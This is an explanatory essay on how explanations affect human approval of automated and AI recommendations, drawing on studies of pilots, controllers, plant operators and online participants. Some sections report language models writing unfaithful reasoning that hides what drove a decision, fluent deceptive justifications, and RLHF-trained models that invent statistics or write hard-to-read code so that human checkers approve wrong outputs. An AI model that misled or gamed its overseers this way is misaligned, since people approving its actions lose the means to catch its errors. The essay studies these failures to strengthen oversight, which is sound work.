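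Even a very inaccurate system can help if its answers are easy enough to check. In one example, a person classifies 80 per cent of pictures correctly and an AI classifies 10 per cent correctly, but the person can tell immediately from the AI's explanations when it is right. The person accepts those answers and classifies the rest alone, so the expected score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent.

Fok and Weld listed 29 tests of explanations from published studies and judged whether each explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. Five did, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the other 24, explanations never clearly produced that result. In three of these, people with the AI did beat both, but they also did so when they saw only its recommendations and confidence. Five successes are few, however, and Fok and Weld decided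 what counted as verifiable after the results were published. A stronger test would have other people classify the explanations without seeing the results.

Their argument explains why highlighting the factors behind a recommendation rarely helps. If a system reaches a wrong answer for a credible reason, the highlighted factors look sensible and the error stays hidden. The factors can also look absurd when the answer is right. An operator who notices this has reason to doubt the answer, but still has to solve the problem from scratch.

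What an operator can verify from an explanation also depends on the question. A path through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest one. Fok and Weld suggest that a person would need to see the shortest path to every exit to verify that. Similarly, a plant optimiser's display of predicted temperatures and pressures may let an operator check that the proposed settings are safe without showing whether they are the cheapest. That may be enough if the gate is there only to prevent accidents. Other recommendations, such as whether to release a defendant based on a predicted chance of reoffending, are impossible to verify at the time.

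Many designers aim instead for a faithful explanation, one that states the factors that produced the system's output. Fok and Weld think this matters less for a single decision, although it can help developers find faults and help users learn a system's limits over time. The valve example supports their view. "Sensor A reads above the limit" would be a faithful explanation of the recommendation, but it would not help the operator tell whether sensor A works. The operator can find the error by checking the other two gauges, which played no part in the computer's reasoning.

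### Reasons with nothing in them

If an explanation can reassure people without helping them check, perhaps it needs no content at all. The best-known evidence comes from a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer with Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz. An experimenter asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier and gave either no reason, a real reason (being in a rush) or an empty one ("because I have to make copies").

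| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| To copy 5 pages | 60% agreed | 93% | 94% |
| To copy 20 pages | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for the small favour but had no effect for the larger favour, apparently because people then thought about what they were agreeing to. An empty reason at an approval gate would therefore probably do most harm when the proposal looks routine.

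In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues had thirty people use a prototype program that recommended food with no explanations, empty ones or real ones. People reported similar levels of trust whether the explanations they saw were empty or real. The study was small and measured self-reported trust, not how many errors people caught. The evidence that empty explanations weaken a real approval gate is still indirect.

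### Making automation visible in nuclear control rooms

Engineers in control rooms usually speak of "transparency" instead of explanation, by which they mean showing operators what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019), licensed crews took part in three experiments in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant. In the first two, crews performed better when displays showed the workings of automation attached to individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefit did not reappear.

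One possible reason is that a crew can compare a valve controller's display directly with the valve and the flow through it, but has to consider the state of the whole plant to judge whether a program has chosen the right next step in a procedure. However, both the displays and the automation differed, so the experiments cannot show which mattered. The third result is more worrying for approval gates, because a system that asks permission to act usually resembles the procedure automation more than a valve controller.

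A later report, *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020), reviewed tests of the most prominent design model for transparent displays. US military researchers developed the model, which adds information in layers: the system's current actions and goals, then its reasons, then the outcomes it predicts. Performance and trust improved in some tests, but the results were inconsistent, and the effects on people's awareness of the situation were weak. Different teams also put different information in the same layer.

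Skraaning and colleagues warn that showing operators everything would almost certainly overload them, but they also describe the danger of telling them too little. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Boeing left this software out of the pilots' manual and training. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor activated the software, and the pilots struggled against a system they had no means of understanding.

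In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret layered displays from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. More transparency improved the navigators' awareness of the situation without adding to their workload, but they took longer to understand displays that showed the system's reasoning. That delay might be harmless on the open sea but dangerous in a crowded strait.

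More studies of transparency concern people who watch automation than people who approve its proposals. In the systematic review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, participants responded to proposals in only six studies (35 per cent).

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reported that greater transparency helped people use automation more accurately. Letting them choose how much information to see added no benefit, so designers cannot solve information overload just by giving operators that choice. One of its experiments involved 88 undergraduates managing uncrewed vehicles. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), participants steered simulated ships with an imperfect aid. When told beforehand which information the aid used, they followed it more often and performed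 better. But following a mostly reliable aid more often can raise the average score even if people catch fewer of its errors. For an approval gate, researchers would need to report the results for wrong advice separately.

### Air traffic controllers who disagreed

A European project called MAHALO tested how working air traffic controllers responded to AI advice that came with explanations. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden, 32 of whom provided usable data. When two aircraft were on course to pass too close to each other, an AI system advised turning one of them. The controller could accept the advice, adjust the turn or choose another solution.

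The simplest version of the screen showed only a line for the new heading. Another version added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would lead to a conflict. The fullest version also included a sentence that explained the solution and gave the system's target distance between the aircraft.

The researchers expected fuller explanations to make controllers respond more favourably, but they found no significant overall effect, and responses tended to be less favourable. Controllers differ in how much space they like to leave between aircraft, and the explanations made it easier to see when the advice left more or less than they wanted. In one Italian scenario with the fullest explanation, controllers whose usual margin was close to that of the system's "optimal" advice typically kept the advised distance. The others changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles.

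Westin and colleagues argue that explanations should support informed decisions, and that better understanding need not produce more agreement. A designer who judged explanations by how often operators accept advice would call this result a failure. Informed decisions are a sensible aim for an approval gate too. However, the trials varied how closely the advice matched controllers' preferences and did not test whether controllers could catch dangerous advice, so the changes seen in the trials do not count as errors caught.

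The engineer Fitri Trapsilawati tested dangerous advice in experiments that the psychologist Christopher Wickens describes in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021). The 48 participants had experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended ways to resolve conflicts between aircraft, and for several sessions it was always right. Then it recommended a manoeuvre that would send an aircraft into the path of a third aircraft. A normal radar screen shows traffic from above, which makes conflicts between climbing and descending aircraft hard to see. Half the participants also had a display that showed the traffic from the side.

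In normal use, participants with the side view did only a little better than those without it. The aid's first failure greatly harmed the performance of participants without the side view, but harmed the others far less. The side view showed where the aircraft were, without giving a reason for the recommendation, so participants could see for themselves where the recommended climb would lead.

Trained operators can make better use of this kind of evidence than most online participants could. A controller can see a conflict in a picture of the traffic, and a plant operator may recognise a failed sensor from the shape of its trace. They can also compare the advice with their own ideas of a good solution. A person with no knowledge of the task may have to judge a recommendation by how reasonable its explanation sounds. But Mosier's pilots showed that experts do not always check the evidence.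 The contrast between experts and novices is also inferred from separate studies, which did not give both groups the same task and explanations.

### Displays that inform and displays that command

A designer can also leave out the recommendation and show the operator only the state of the system. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two approaches in a 2001 simulator study of ice on aircraft. Ice on the wings or the tail can cause a loss of control, but each needs a different response, and pilots have little time to work out where the ice is.

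Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 approaches in icing conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing how to respond. Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with none, particularly pilots with the command display. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

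A pilot who is given a command only has to comply, but one who is given a status display must still decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the aircraft is not behaving as the display indicates. Wickens describes a similar result from a simulated robotic arm. Some volunteers steered the arm along a guidance line, while others let an autopilot do it. The autopilot gave better results as long as the line was right. When wrong coordinates led the line into a table, the volunteers using the autopilot did worse than those steering manually. Wickens also cites a meta-analysis which found that the more of the decision a system takes over, the more it helps when it is right and the more it harms when it fails.

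Replacing commands with status information therefore deprives operators of some of the help they would get from correct advice. Commands may be the better choice if the advice is nearly always right and the operator has only seconds to act.

A status display can also be wrong for the same reason as the command it replaces. The icing display showed what an imperfect system had concluded about the ice, and pilots could not quickly inspect the tail themselves. Trapsilawati's side view was more useful because it showed the positions of the aircraft, which were correct even when the advice was not. In the chemical plant, a "high pressure" lamp would be a status display, but if it used the failed sensor, it would light up just when the computer wrongly recommended closing the valve.

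## What fluent justifications from language models do to approval

A warning lamp labelled "high pressure" gives a plant operator only a two-word reason to close a valve. A language model can write a paragraph of reasons, which might name the vessel, give the rise in pressure over the last ten minutes and estimate when the pressure will reach the limit. The same model could write an equally fluent paragraph defending the decision to leave the valve open if someone asked for one.

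Language models have made it easier to produce a convincing case for a wrong answer. Bansal's team had to write theirs by hand, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, generated theirs with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They gave it a statement and had it continue from "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", and it produced specific reasons either way.

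Highlights that look absurd can warn an operator, but fluent prose removes much of that warning. Ibrahim and colleagues note that language models can state invented facts as confidently as true ones, and that citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing make them resemble experts. An operator may learn nothing about a model's accuracy from its tone, whereas a colleague who is guessing often sounds unsure.

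### False, selective and unfaithful arguments

Suppose again that one of the vessel's three pressure gauges has failed and its reading is climbing, while the other two hold steady. A language model could defend closing the valve with a false claim, such as "All three gauges show the pressure rising." The operator can refute this by looking at the gauges.

A selective argument is harder to catch than one with false figures. "Sensor A has risen by 8 per cent in ten minutes and will reach the limit at 14:20 if this continues" matches the screen exactly, so an operator who checks every figure in it will find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the operator has to ask what the argument leaves out and know the plant well enough to remember the other two gauges.

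An unfaithful argument omits what drove the output. The model may have recommended closing the valve mainly because a note in the shift log said a supervisor wanted it closed, while its paragraph discusses only the pressure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), which is about language models that judge other systems' work, uses the term "rationalization bias" for systematically producing text that persuades people but cites features that did not cause the decision.

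An operator can't detect an unfaithful argument by checking it against the plant, because every figure may be right and the valve may even need closing. The danger is that the operator confirms the pressure readings without checking whether the supervisor's note behind the recommendation was out of date.

A single explanation can have all these faults, and fixing one does not fix the others. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), therefore treats an explanation's plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness to the reader as distinct qualities that need separate tests.

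### How often models leave out what influenced them

Researchers can measure faithfulness by planting a known influence on a model's answer. They add a hint to a question, select the cases in which the hint affected the answer, and check whether the model's written reasoning acknowledges it. *Lie to Me* (2026) applied this test to 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 cases where it had influenced the answer, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

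These figures depend heavily on how the reasoning is scored. *Lie to Me* relied mainly on another language model as judge, but a second automated procedure gave an average of 82.6 per cent. The second procedure raised one model's score from 56.9 to 80.2 per cent and lowered another's from 81.0 to 71.9.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning which fails to mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In its experiments, models answered the same question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts in nearly 90 per cent of cases, though two others did so in fewer than half. Extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in metadata. The distinction may matter to researchers, but an operator normally sees one explanation and isn't told about the omitted factor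 either way.

Planted hints are artificial, but in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden influences in more ordinary decisions. They gave seven language models pairs of job, loan and university applications that differed in one respect. They flagged an influence if it shifted the decisions but the model cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the responses where the decision changed.

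One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem. It approved the other, arguing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. A loan officer who checked the ratio would have found it correct both times. An approver would have to compare the two decisions to see the fault, but approvers usually see one application at a time.

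Arcuschin and colleagues found a small effect in 2,500 applications, with Claude approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The models also disclosed many influences. When the researchers reported no hidden bias, it was usually because the model had mentioned the factor, although they counted even a remark that the factor was irrelevant.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions, for example of a patient who might have heart disease, and recorded each model's answer and explanation. Other language models then predicted its answer to a slightly different case, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removed:

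score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictions are right 80 per cent of the time without the explanation and 85 per cent with it, the score is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Their own explanations also improved predictions more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. This counts against one reason *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives for doubting such explanations, which is that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs.

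But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next case wrong after reading one. In one test, a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who approved the first decision because they agreed with the principle would have approved a rule that the model did not follow.

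Larger models may explain themselves more faithfully. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input to change their own answer, then tested whether the answer changed. The success rate rose 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found a similar trend in two families of open models, but no clear trend among the leading commercial models.

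The observers in Mayne's experiment were trying to predict the model, whereas an operator has to decide whether the model is right, so none of these percentages measures how often operators would catch mistakes. An explanation can help people predict a model well while making its mistakes more convincing. To learn how explanations affect approval, researchers have to test them on people.

### Neutral prose and extreme persuasion

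Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested 320 online participants in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Half judged whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than a certain amount, and half judged whether secondary-school students would pass a course. Each participant judged 20 people and saw a table of facts and a GPT-4o prediction for each one. The predictions were right about 67 to 69 per cent of the time on the students and 72 to 76 per cent on the census.

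A quarter of the participants saw only the prediction. The others then saw an explanation appear word by word, as in a chatbot. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation, depending on the group. The three versions were similar in length and reading difficulty, but the extreme version contained exaggerated and manipulative language. Finally, participants gave their own answer, rated their confidence in it and learned whether they were right.

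Contrary to what Marusich and colleagues had predicted, stronger persuasion did not make people follow the AI more or answer less accurately. Neither accuracy nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy differed significantly between the groups. Participants followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with its prediction alone. The increase with moderately persuasive explanations fell just short of significance. Extreme persuasion did not raise reliance further, perhaps because participants found it unconvincing.

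Participants followed a mostly correct AI more often when it gave explanations, but their accuracy did not improve as expected. The researchers looked for the reason in exploratory analyses. Participants who saw only the prediction followed it noticeably more often when it was right than when it was wrong. With an explanation, reliance on wrong predictions seemed to rise at least as much as reliance on right ones, so participants were apparently worse at telling the two apart.

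A little arithmetic shows how the two changes can cancel out. Let *a* be the share of predictions that are right, and suppose an explanation raises acceptance of right predictions by *x* percentage points and of wrong ones by *y*. Accuracy then changes by

*a* × *x* − (1 − *a*) × *y*.

If the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, an explanation that raises acceptance by 3 percentage points for right predictions and 7 for wrong ones leaves accuracy unchanged. If the same explanation had the same effect at an approval gate where 99 proposals in 100 are sound, the share of correct decisions would rise by 2.9 points, but the share of unsound proposals caught would fall by 7. A manager who looked only at the first figure would conclude that the explanation had helped.

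The other exploratory results give no reason to prefer persuasive text.

| What participants saw | Did better than the AI, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 24 |
| Neutral explanation | 25 |
| Persuasive explanation | 18 |
| Extremely persuasive explanation | 19 |

These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Participants also took longest to answer after an extremely persuasive explanation, although timing started only once the whole text had appeared.

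The neutral explanations are the more worrying part of the experiment, because they suggest that ordinary, well-written prose can make people accept more wrong answers without any rhetoric. Instructing an AI agent to avoid exaggeration and pressure in its justifications would, in this experiment, have removed the text that people found easiest to resist and kept the text that raised their reliance.

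The evidence for this harm is modest. The overall effect on reliance was small, and the finding about wrong predictions needs a planned test. The explanations also added no evidence, because participants already had the facts in the table. An operator may learn something useful from a justification that reports readings from another screen. However, participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, so they could correct their reliance. Many operators never get that chance.

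### Length and deceptive reasons

People may also treat length as a sign of quality. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked participants to estimate the chance that a model's answer was correct. In one experiment, 179 people saw answers with either a bare statement of confidence, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]", or the same statement followed by a short or long explanation. The bare statements had about nine words and the long explanations typically had 64 to 115.

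People grew more confident in an answer as its explanation got longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this by the chance that people would rate a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. People scored 0.57 with the bare statement and 0.54 with the long explanation.

A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers. These probabilities, read directly, separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of about 0.75 to 0.78, while people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. The explanations left out most of the information about correctness that the probabilities contained.

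These participants could seldom judge the answers themselves. When they replaced the model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39 per cent of the time. An operator with a working gauge is better placed to judge, but the result is a fair warning for cases where the operator has little except the text to rely on.

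Danry and colleagues tested explanations that argued for false conclusions. Their 1,192 online participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then received an AI verdict and could revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw GPT-3's reasons for it.

| Effect on belief in news headlines, on the five-point scale | False headline labelled true | True headline labelled false |
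|---|---|---|
| The wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of adding reasons | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The wrong verdict alone caused most of the harm, and adding reasons increased that harm by a little under half. At an approval gate, the proposal corresponds to the verdict, so removing the justification would leave most of this influence in place.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is limited evidence that deception is more persuasive, because people who already lean towards the truth have further to move when an explanation supports a falsehood, and the researchers had not preregistered the comparison.

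Participants who did well on a test of reflective thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading one, although self-rated knowledge is not the same as expertise. People believed false headlines less when the explanation's reasons would not have established the conclusion even if true. This offers little protection against an argument that is logically sound but leaves out relevant facts.

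The researchers had screened the explanations to test deception at its most persuasive, so unfiltered text from GPT-3 might have persuaded fewer people. Even they had trouble checking facts. One of their trivia examples labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and treats the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although flight recorders are orange. The figures in the table come from the news headlines, not the trivia.

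### When people can open the evidence

Danry's participants had no documents to check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online participants fact-checked eight claims with the evidence available. For each claim, they saw an AI verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could click open to see the documents behind the verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

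One group saw only the verdict and its certainty. Another read a language model's reasons for the verdict, and a third read the model's reasons for being more or less certain. The results can be described in the terms used for approval gates if "do more research" counts as a refusal.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate (wrong verdicts refused) | 64% | 61% | 68% |
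| False rejection rate (correct verdicts refused) | 27% | 24% | 29% |
| Participants who opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on either kind of refusal, which is a counterexample to the idea that fluent reasons always increase overreliance. Participants cited the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else, and some used the explanations to test the AI. One wrote that reading them made it possible to "spot errors in the AI's logic", since someone with the document open can see when an explanation misrepresents it.

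Far fewer people opened all the evidence when they had an explanation to read (last row of the table). The catch rate did not measurably fall, but half of the eight claims in a session had wrong verdicts, so people had good reason to stay alert. At a gate where one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, the same habit of reading the summary instead of the documents might do more harm, though this experiment did not test that.

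The set-up of a task seems to affect how much attention people pay to an AI's verdict. In an earlier version of their task, Warren and colleagues let volunteers take as long as they liked to decide whether a claim was true, and people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. Adding the time limit and changing the question to one about using the AI's verdict made people pay more attention to it. Approval gates in busy workplaces resemble the revised task.

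Citing sources can also reduce overreliance on a language model's answers, as it did in an earlier question-answering experiment that Warren and colleagues describe. But participants clicked on a source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and the experimenters had made sure that the sources contained correct information. Sources would offer less protection if a model attached real but irrelevant ones to wrong answers. Warren's own participants, who did not know where their documents came from, sometimes took statistics in them as a sign of reliability.

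Steyvers and colleagues also found that people lowered their confidence when an explanation began "I am not sure". The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, with unsure wording for low probability and confident wording for high. In this set, people's confidence was much closer to the models' true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on responses already collected, and using the method would require a developer to have access to the probabilities and make the model's wording follow them.

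### Training on human approval

Language models may make persuasive errors partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs. Developers then train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its outputs get high predicted ratings. If raters approve of answers that look right but are wrong, training can reinforce such answers.

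*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in two tasks. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, a model wrote programs, and ten students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to test each program. The programming model was rewarded during training for passing two simple tests, which the researchers chose to resemble how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

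| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a scoring program trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a scoring program trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the catch rate on the questions fell from 53–59 per cent to 30–35 per cent, although the models had barely become more accurate. People were still trying, since they used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

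The trained model invented statistics that convinced a reader, and it picked passages from the text that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even someone who looked up the quotation could be misled. Before training, its arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the tests the students thought of.

Two years later, these results look much less general. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short during training that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The scoring program was not given the passage, so it could not reward the model for being right. Since the model could not learn to answer correctly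 under these conditions, it could learn almost nothing except how to sound right.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repeated the training for the general scoring program with the full passages and a newer model that had room for them. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and the model no longer earned higher scores while giving worse answers. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, the model learned little. The original pattern still did not return, which suggests that it was fragile.

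Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that training software commonly truncates text, and that they deliberately withheld the passage because real raters don't have time to check long documents. The second argument is somewhat persuasive, but the original paper presented its methods as standard practice without mentioning the truncation or the withheld passage.

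Chandna and his co-authors did not repeat the human part of the study or retrain the programming model. Wen's figures are therefore still evidence that people can become much worse at judging a model's errors after the model is trained, but they are poor evidence that RLHF normally has this effect. Together, the two sets of results suggest that training on approval is most dangerous when the approver cannot see the evidence.

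A log of operators' decisions at an approval gate could be used as human ratings to train an agent. Chandna and his co-authors accept that training on users' feedback has led commercial systems to mislead people. If a developer trained an agent on operators' approvals, and the operators had mostly not checked the proposals, the agent could learn to write justifications that get accepted. For a proposal about a pump, whether the pump failed afterwards would be a better training signal than whether the operator pressed "accept".

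### How far the evidence reaches operators

The participants in these experiments were online workers, freelancers and students. None of the experiments gave a language model's advice to pilots, air traffic controllers or plant operators, so the percentages do not show how often such operators would approve a wrong proposal. The students who checked programs in Wen's experiment came closest to doing skilled work with suitable tools. They could run each program and write their own tests, but still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs.

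Trained operators are probably more likely than most of these participants to notice what a justification leaves out. But expertise also gives operators expectations that a plausible account can match. Some of Mosier's pilots, for example, remembered signs of fire that had never appeared. A written explanation describing those signs could plausibly make such false memories more common, though her experiment did not include one.

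Explanations also take time to read. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the longest typical explanation in Steyvers' experiment (115 words) would take nearly half a minute. An operator with only a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew had, would have about half of it left to look at anything else. This is one reason to consider withholding the explanation until the operator has looked at the evidence.

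## Gate designs that protect the operator's own judgement

Designers have tried several changes to approval gates, such as showing the explanation only after the operator has looked at the evidence. Each change is meant to help with one step in catching an error, from noticing the proposal to refusing it, and nearly all of them slow the operator down.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Approval prompts are most worth keeping for irreversible actions and actions that affect a lot at once. For other actions, the designer can rely on undo and fixed limits.

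Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission prompts state whether the user can reverse an action, and that tools require extra confirmation for actions the user cannot reverse. Many of their survey respondents already made a similar distinction, with 98 per cent more willing to grant an agent read-only access and 69 per cent less willing to let it delete files.

Claude Code applies this idea in auto mode, where an automated check replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) explains that the agent can edit files in the user's project folder without any check because the user can review the edits in version control, which keeps a history of changes.

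Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the damage in time, whereas a fixed limit prevents the damage. Google's operators set such limits on the cooling system. Anthropic designed the check in auto mode never to approve sending code or passwords to outside services, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

A temperature limit is simple to enforce, but a limit on a type of action works only if the software can recognise that type. Yan had a language model sort software tools by their consequences, such as deleting things or spending money, and then simulated a rule banning each type. The rules missed 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4 per cent of the tools they should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user cut the share missed to 11 per cent but raised the share wrongly stopped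 to 7 per cent.

Designers can also have users approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands. But the agent writes the plan before it has seen the results of any step, and one approval covers every step. The user may therefore need to check again along the way.

If an agent carries out 30 steps, each with a 2 per cent chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 45 per cent. If the user checks only at the end, a mistake in step 3 may have spoiled the 27 steps after it. Checking after every ten steps means that no more than ten need redoing, but it adds two interruptions.

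Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for choosing checkpoints by this kind of reasoning. It compares the time a user spends confirming with the time needed to find an error, correct it and redo the work. They had 48 people supervise agents and repair the agents' mistakes, both with the chosen checkpoints and with a single check at the end. The chosen checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5 per cent compared with the single check, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

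The model minimises the time needed to eventually get a task right, so it is a poor guide for steps that can't be reversed by redoing the work, such as sending a payment. Those steps need their own gates, regardless of where the other checkpoints are.

### Deciding before the answer appears

An operator who works out an answer before seeing the machine's answer can compare the two, and has reason for doubt if they differ. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer.

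*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three ways of delaying an AI's suggestion, in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the three delayed designs, participants had to make a decision before seeing the suggestion, click to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

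| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forced designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

On meals the AI got wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, but participants with no AI still did much better. Results did not differ detectably among the three forced designs, so the pause may have mattered as much as committing to an answer.

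Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so forcing appears to have lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right. Suppose the same changes carried over to a gate where one proposal in 100 is wrong. In 10,000 proposals, forcing would prevent 19 mistakes on the 100 wrong ones and add about 500 on the 9,900 sound ones. Forcing would be worthwhile only if a mistake on a wrong proposal did at least 26 times as much harm as a mistake on a sound one. That may be true of shutting down an engine, but probably not of adjusting a cooling fan.

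Participants rated the forced designs as more complex but were not significantly less willing to use them. Across the designs, people who trusted the AI more and liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A designer who chooses between gates by user satisfaction could therefore pick the wrong one.

Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

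The kind of question matters too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing projects, three of which contained planted errors. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify what the plan assumed, another had to say how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third answered both questions, and the rest answered neither.

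Participants who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who were asked a "what if" question accepted it most often, although participants found the "what if" question more helpful. But neither group differed significantly from those who answered no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between participants linked the assumptions question to less accurate feedback than no question. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for adding either question to a gate.

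A specific question such as "What does the second gauge read?" directs the operator to evidence that could contradict the proposal, whereas a general one such as "What might be wrong here?" leaves them to guess where to look. Answering the specific question also takes less time than working out a complete answer. But working out a complete answer keeps the operator in practice, a benefit that short experiments cannot measure.

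### Entering the critical value

Air traffic control has long relied on a more active confirmation than a click. When a controller clears an aircraft to a new altitude by radio, the pilot reads the altitude back. The pilot has to take in the number to repeat it, and the controller can catch a mishearing. But a controller can hear the number they expect instead of the one the pilot said, and a pilot can accurately read back a clearance that was wrong to begin with.

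*Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and Schechter, 2013) reports a randomised hospital trial of two ways to stop clinicians from ordering drugs and tests with the wrong patient's record open. One group had to click to confirm the patient's displayed name, gender and age. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, clicking reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 per cent and typing by 41 per cent, compared with no extra step.

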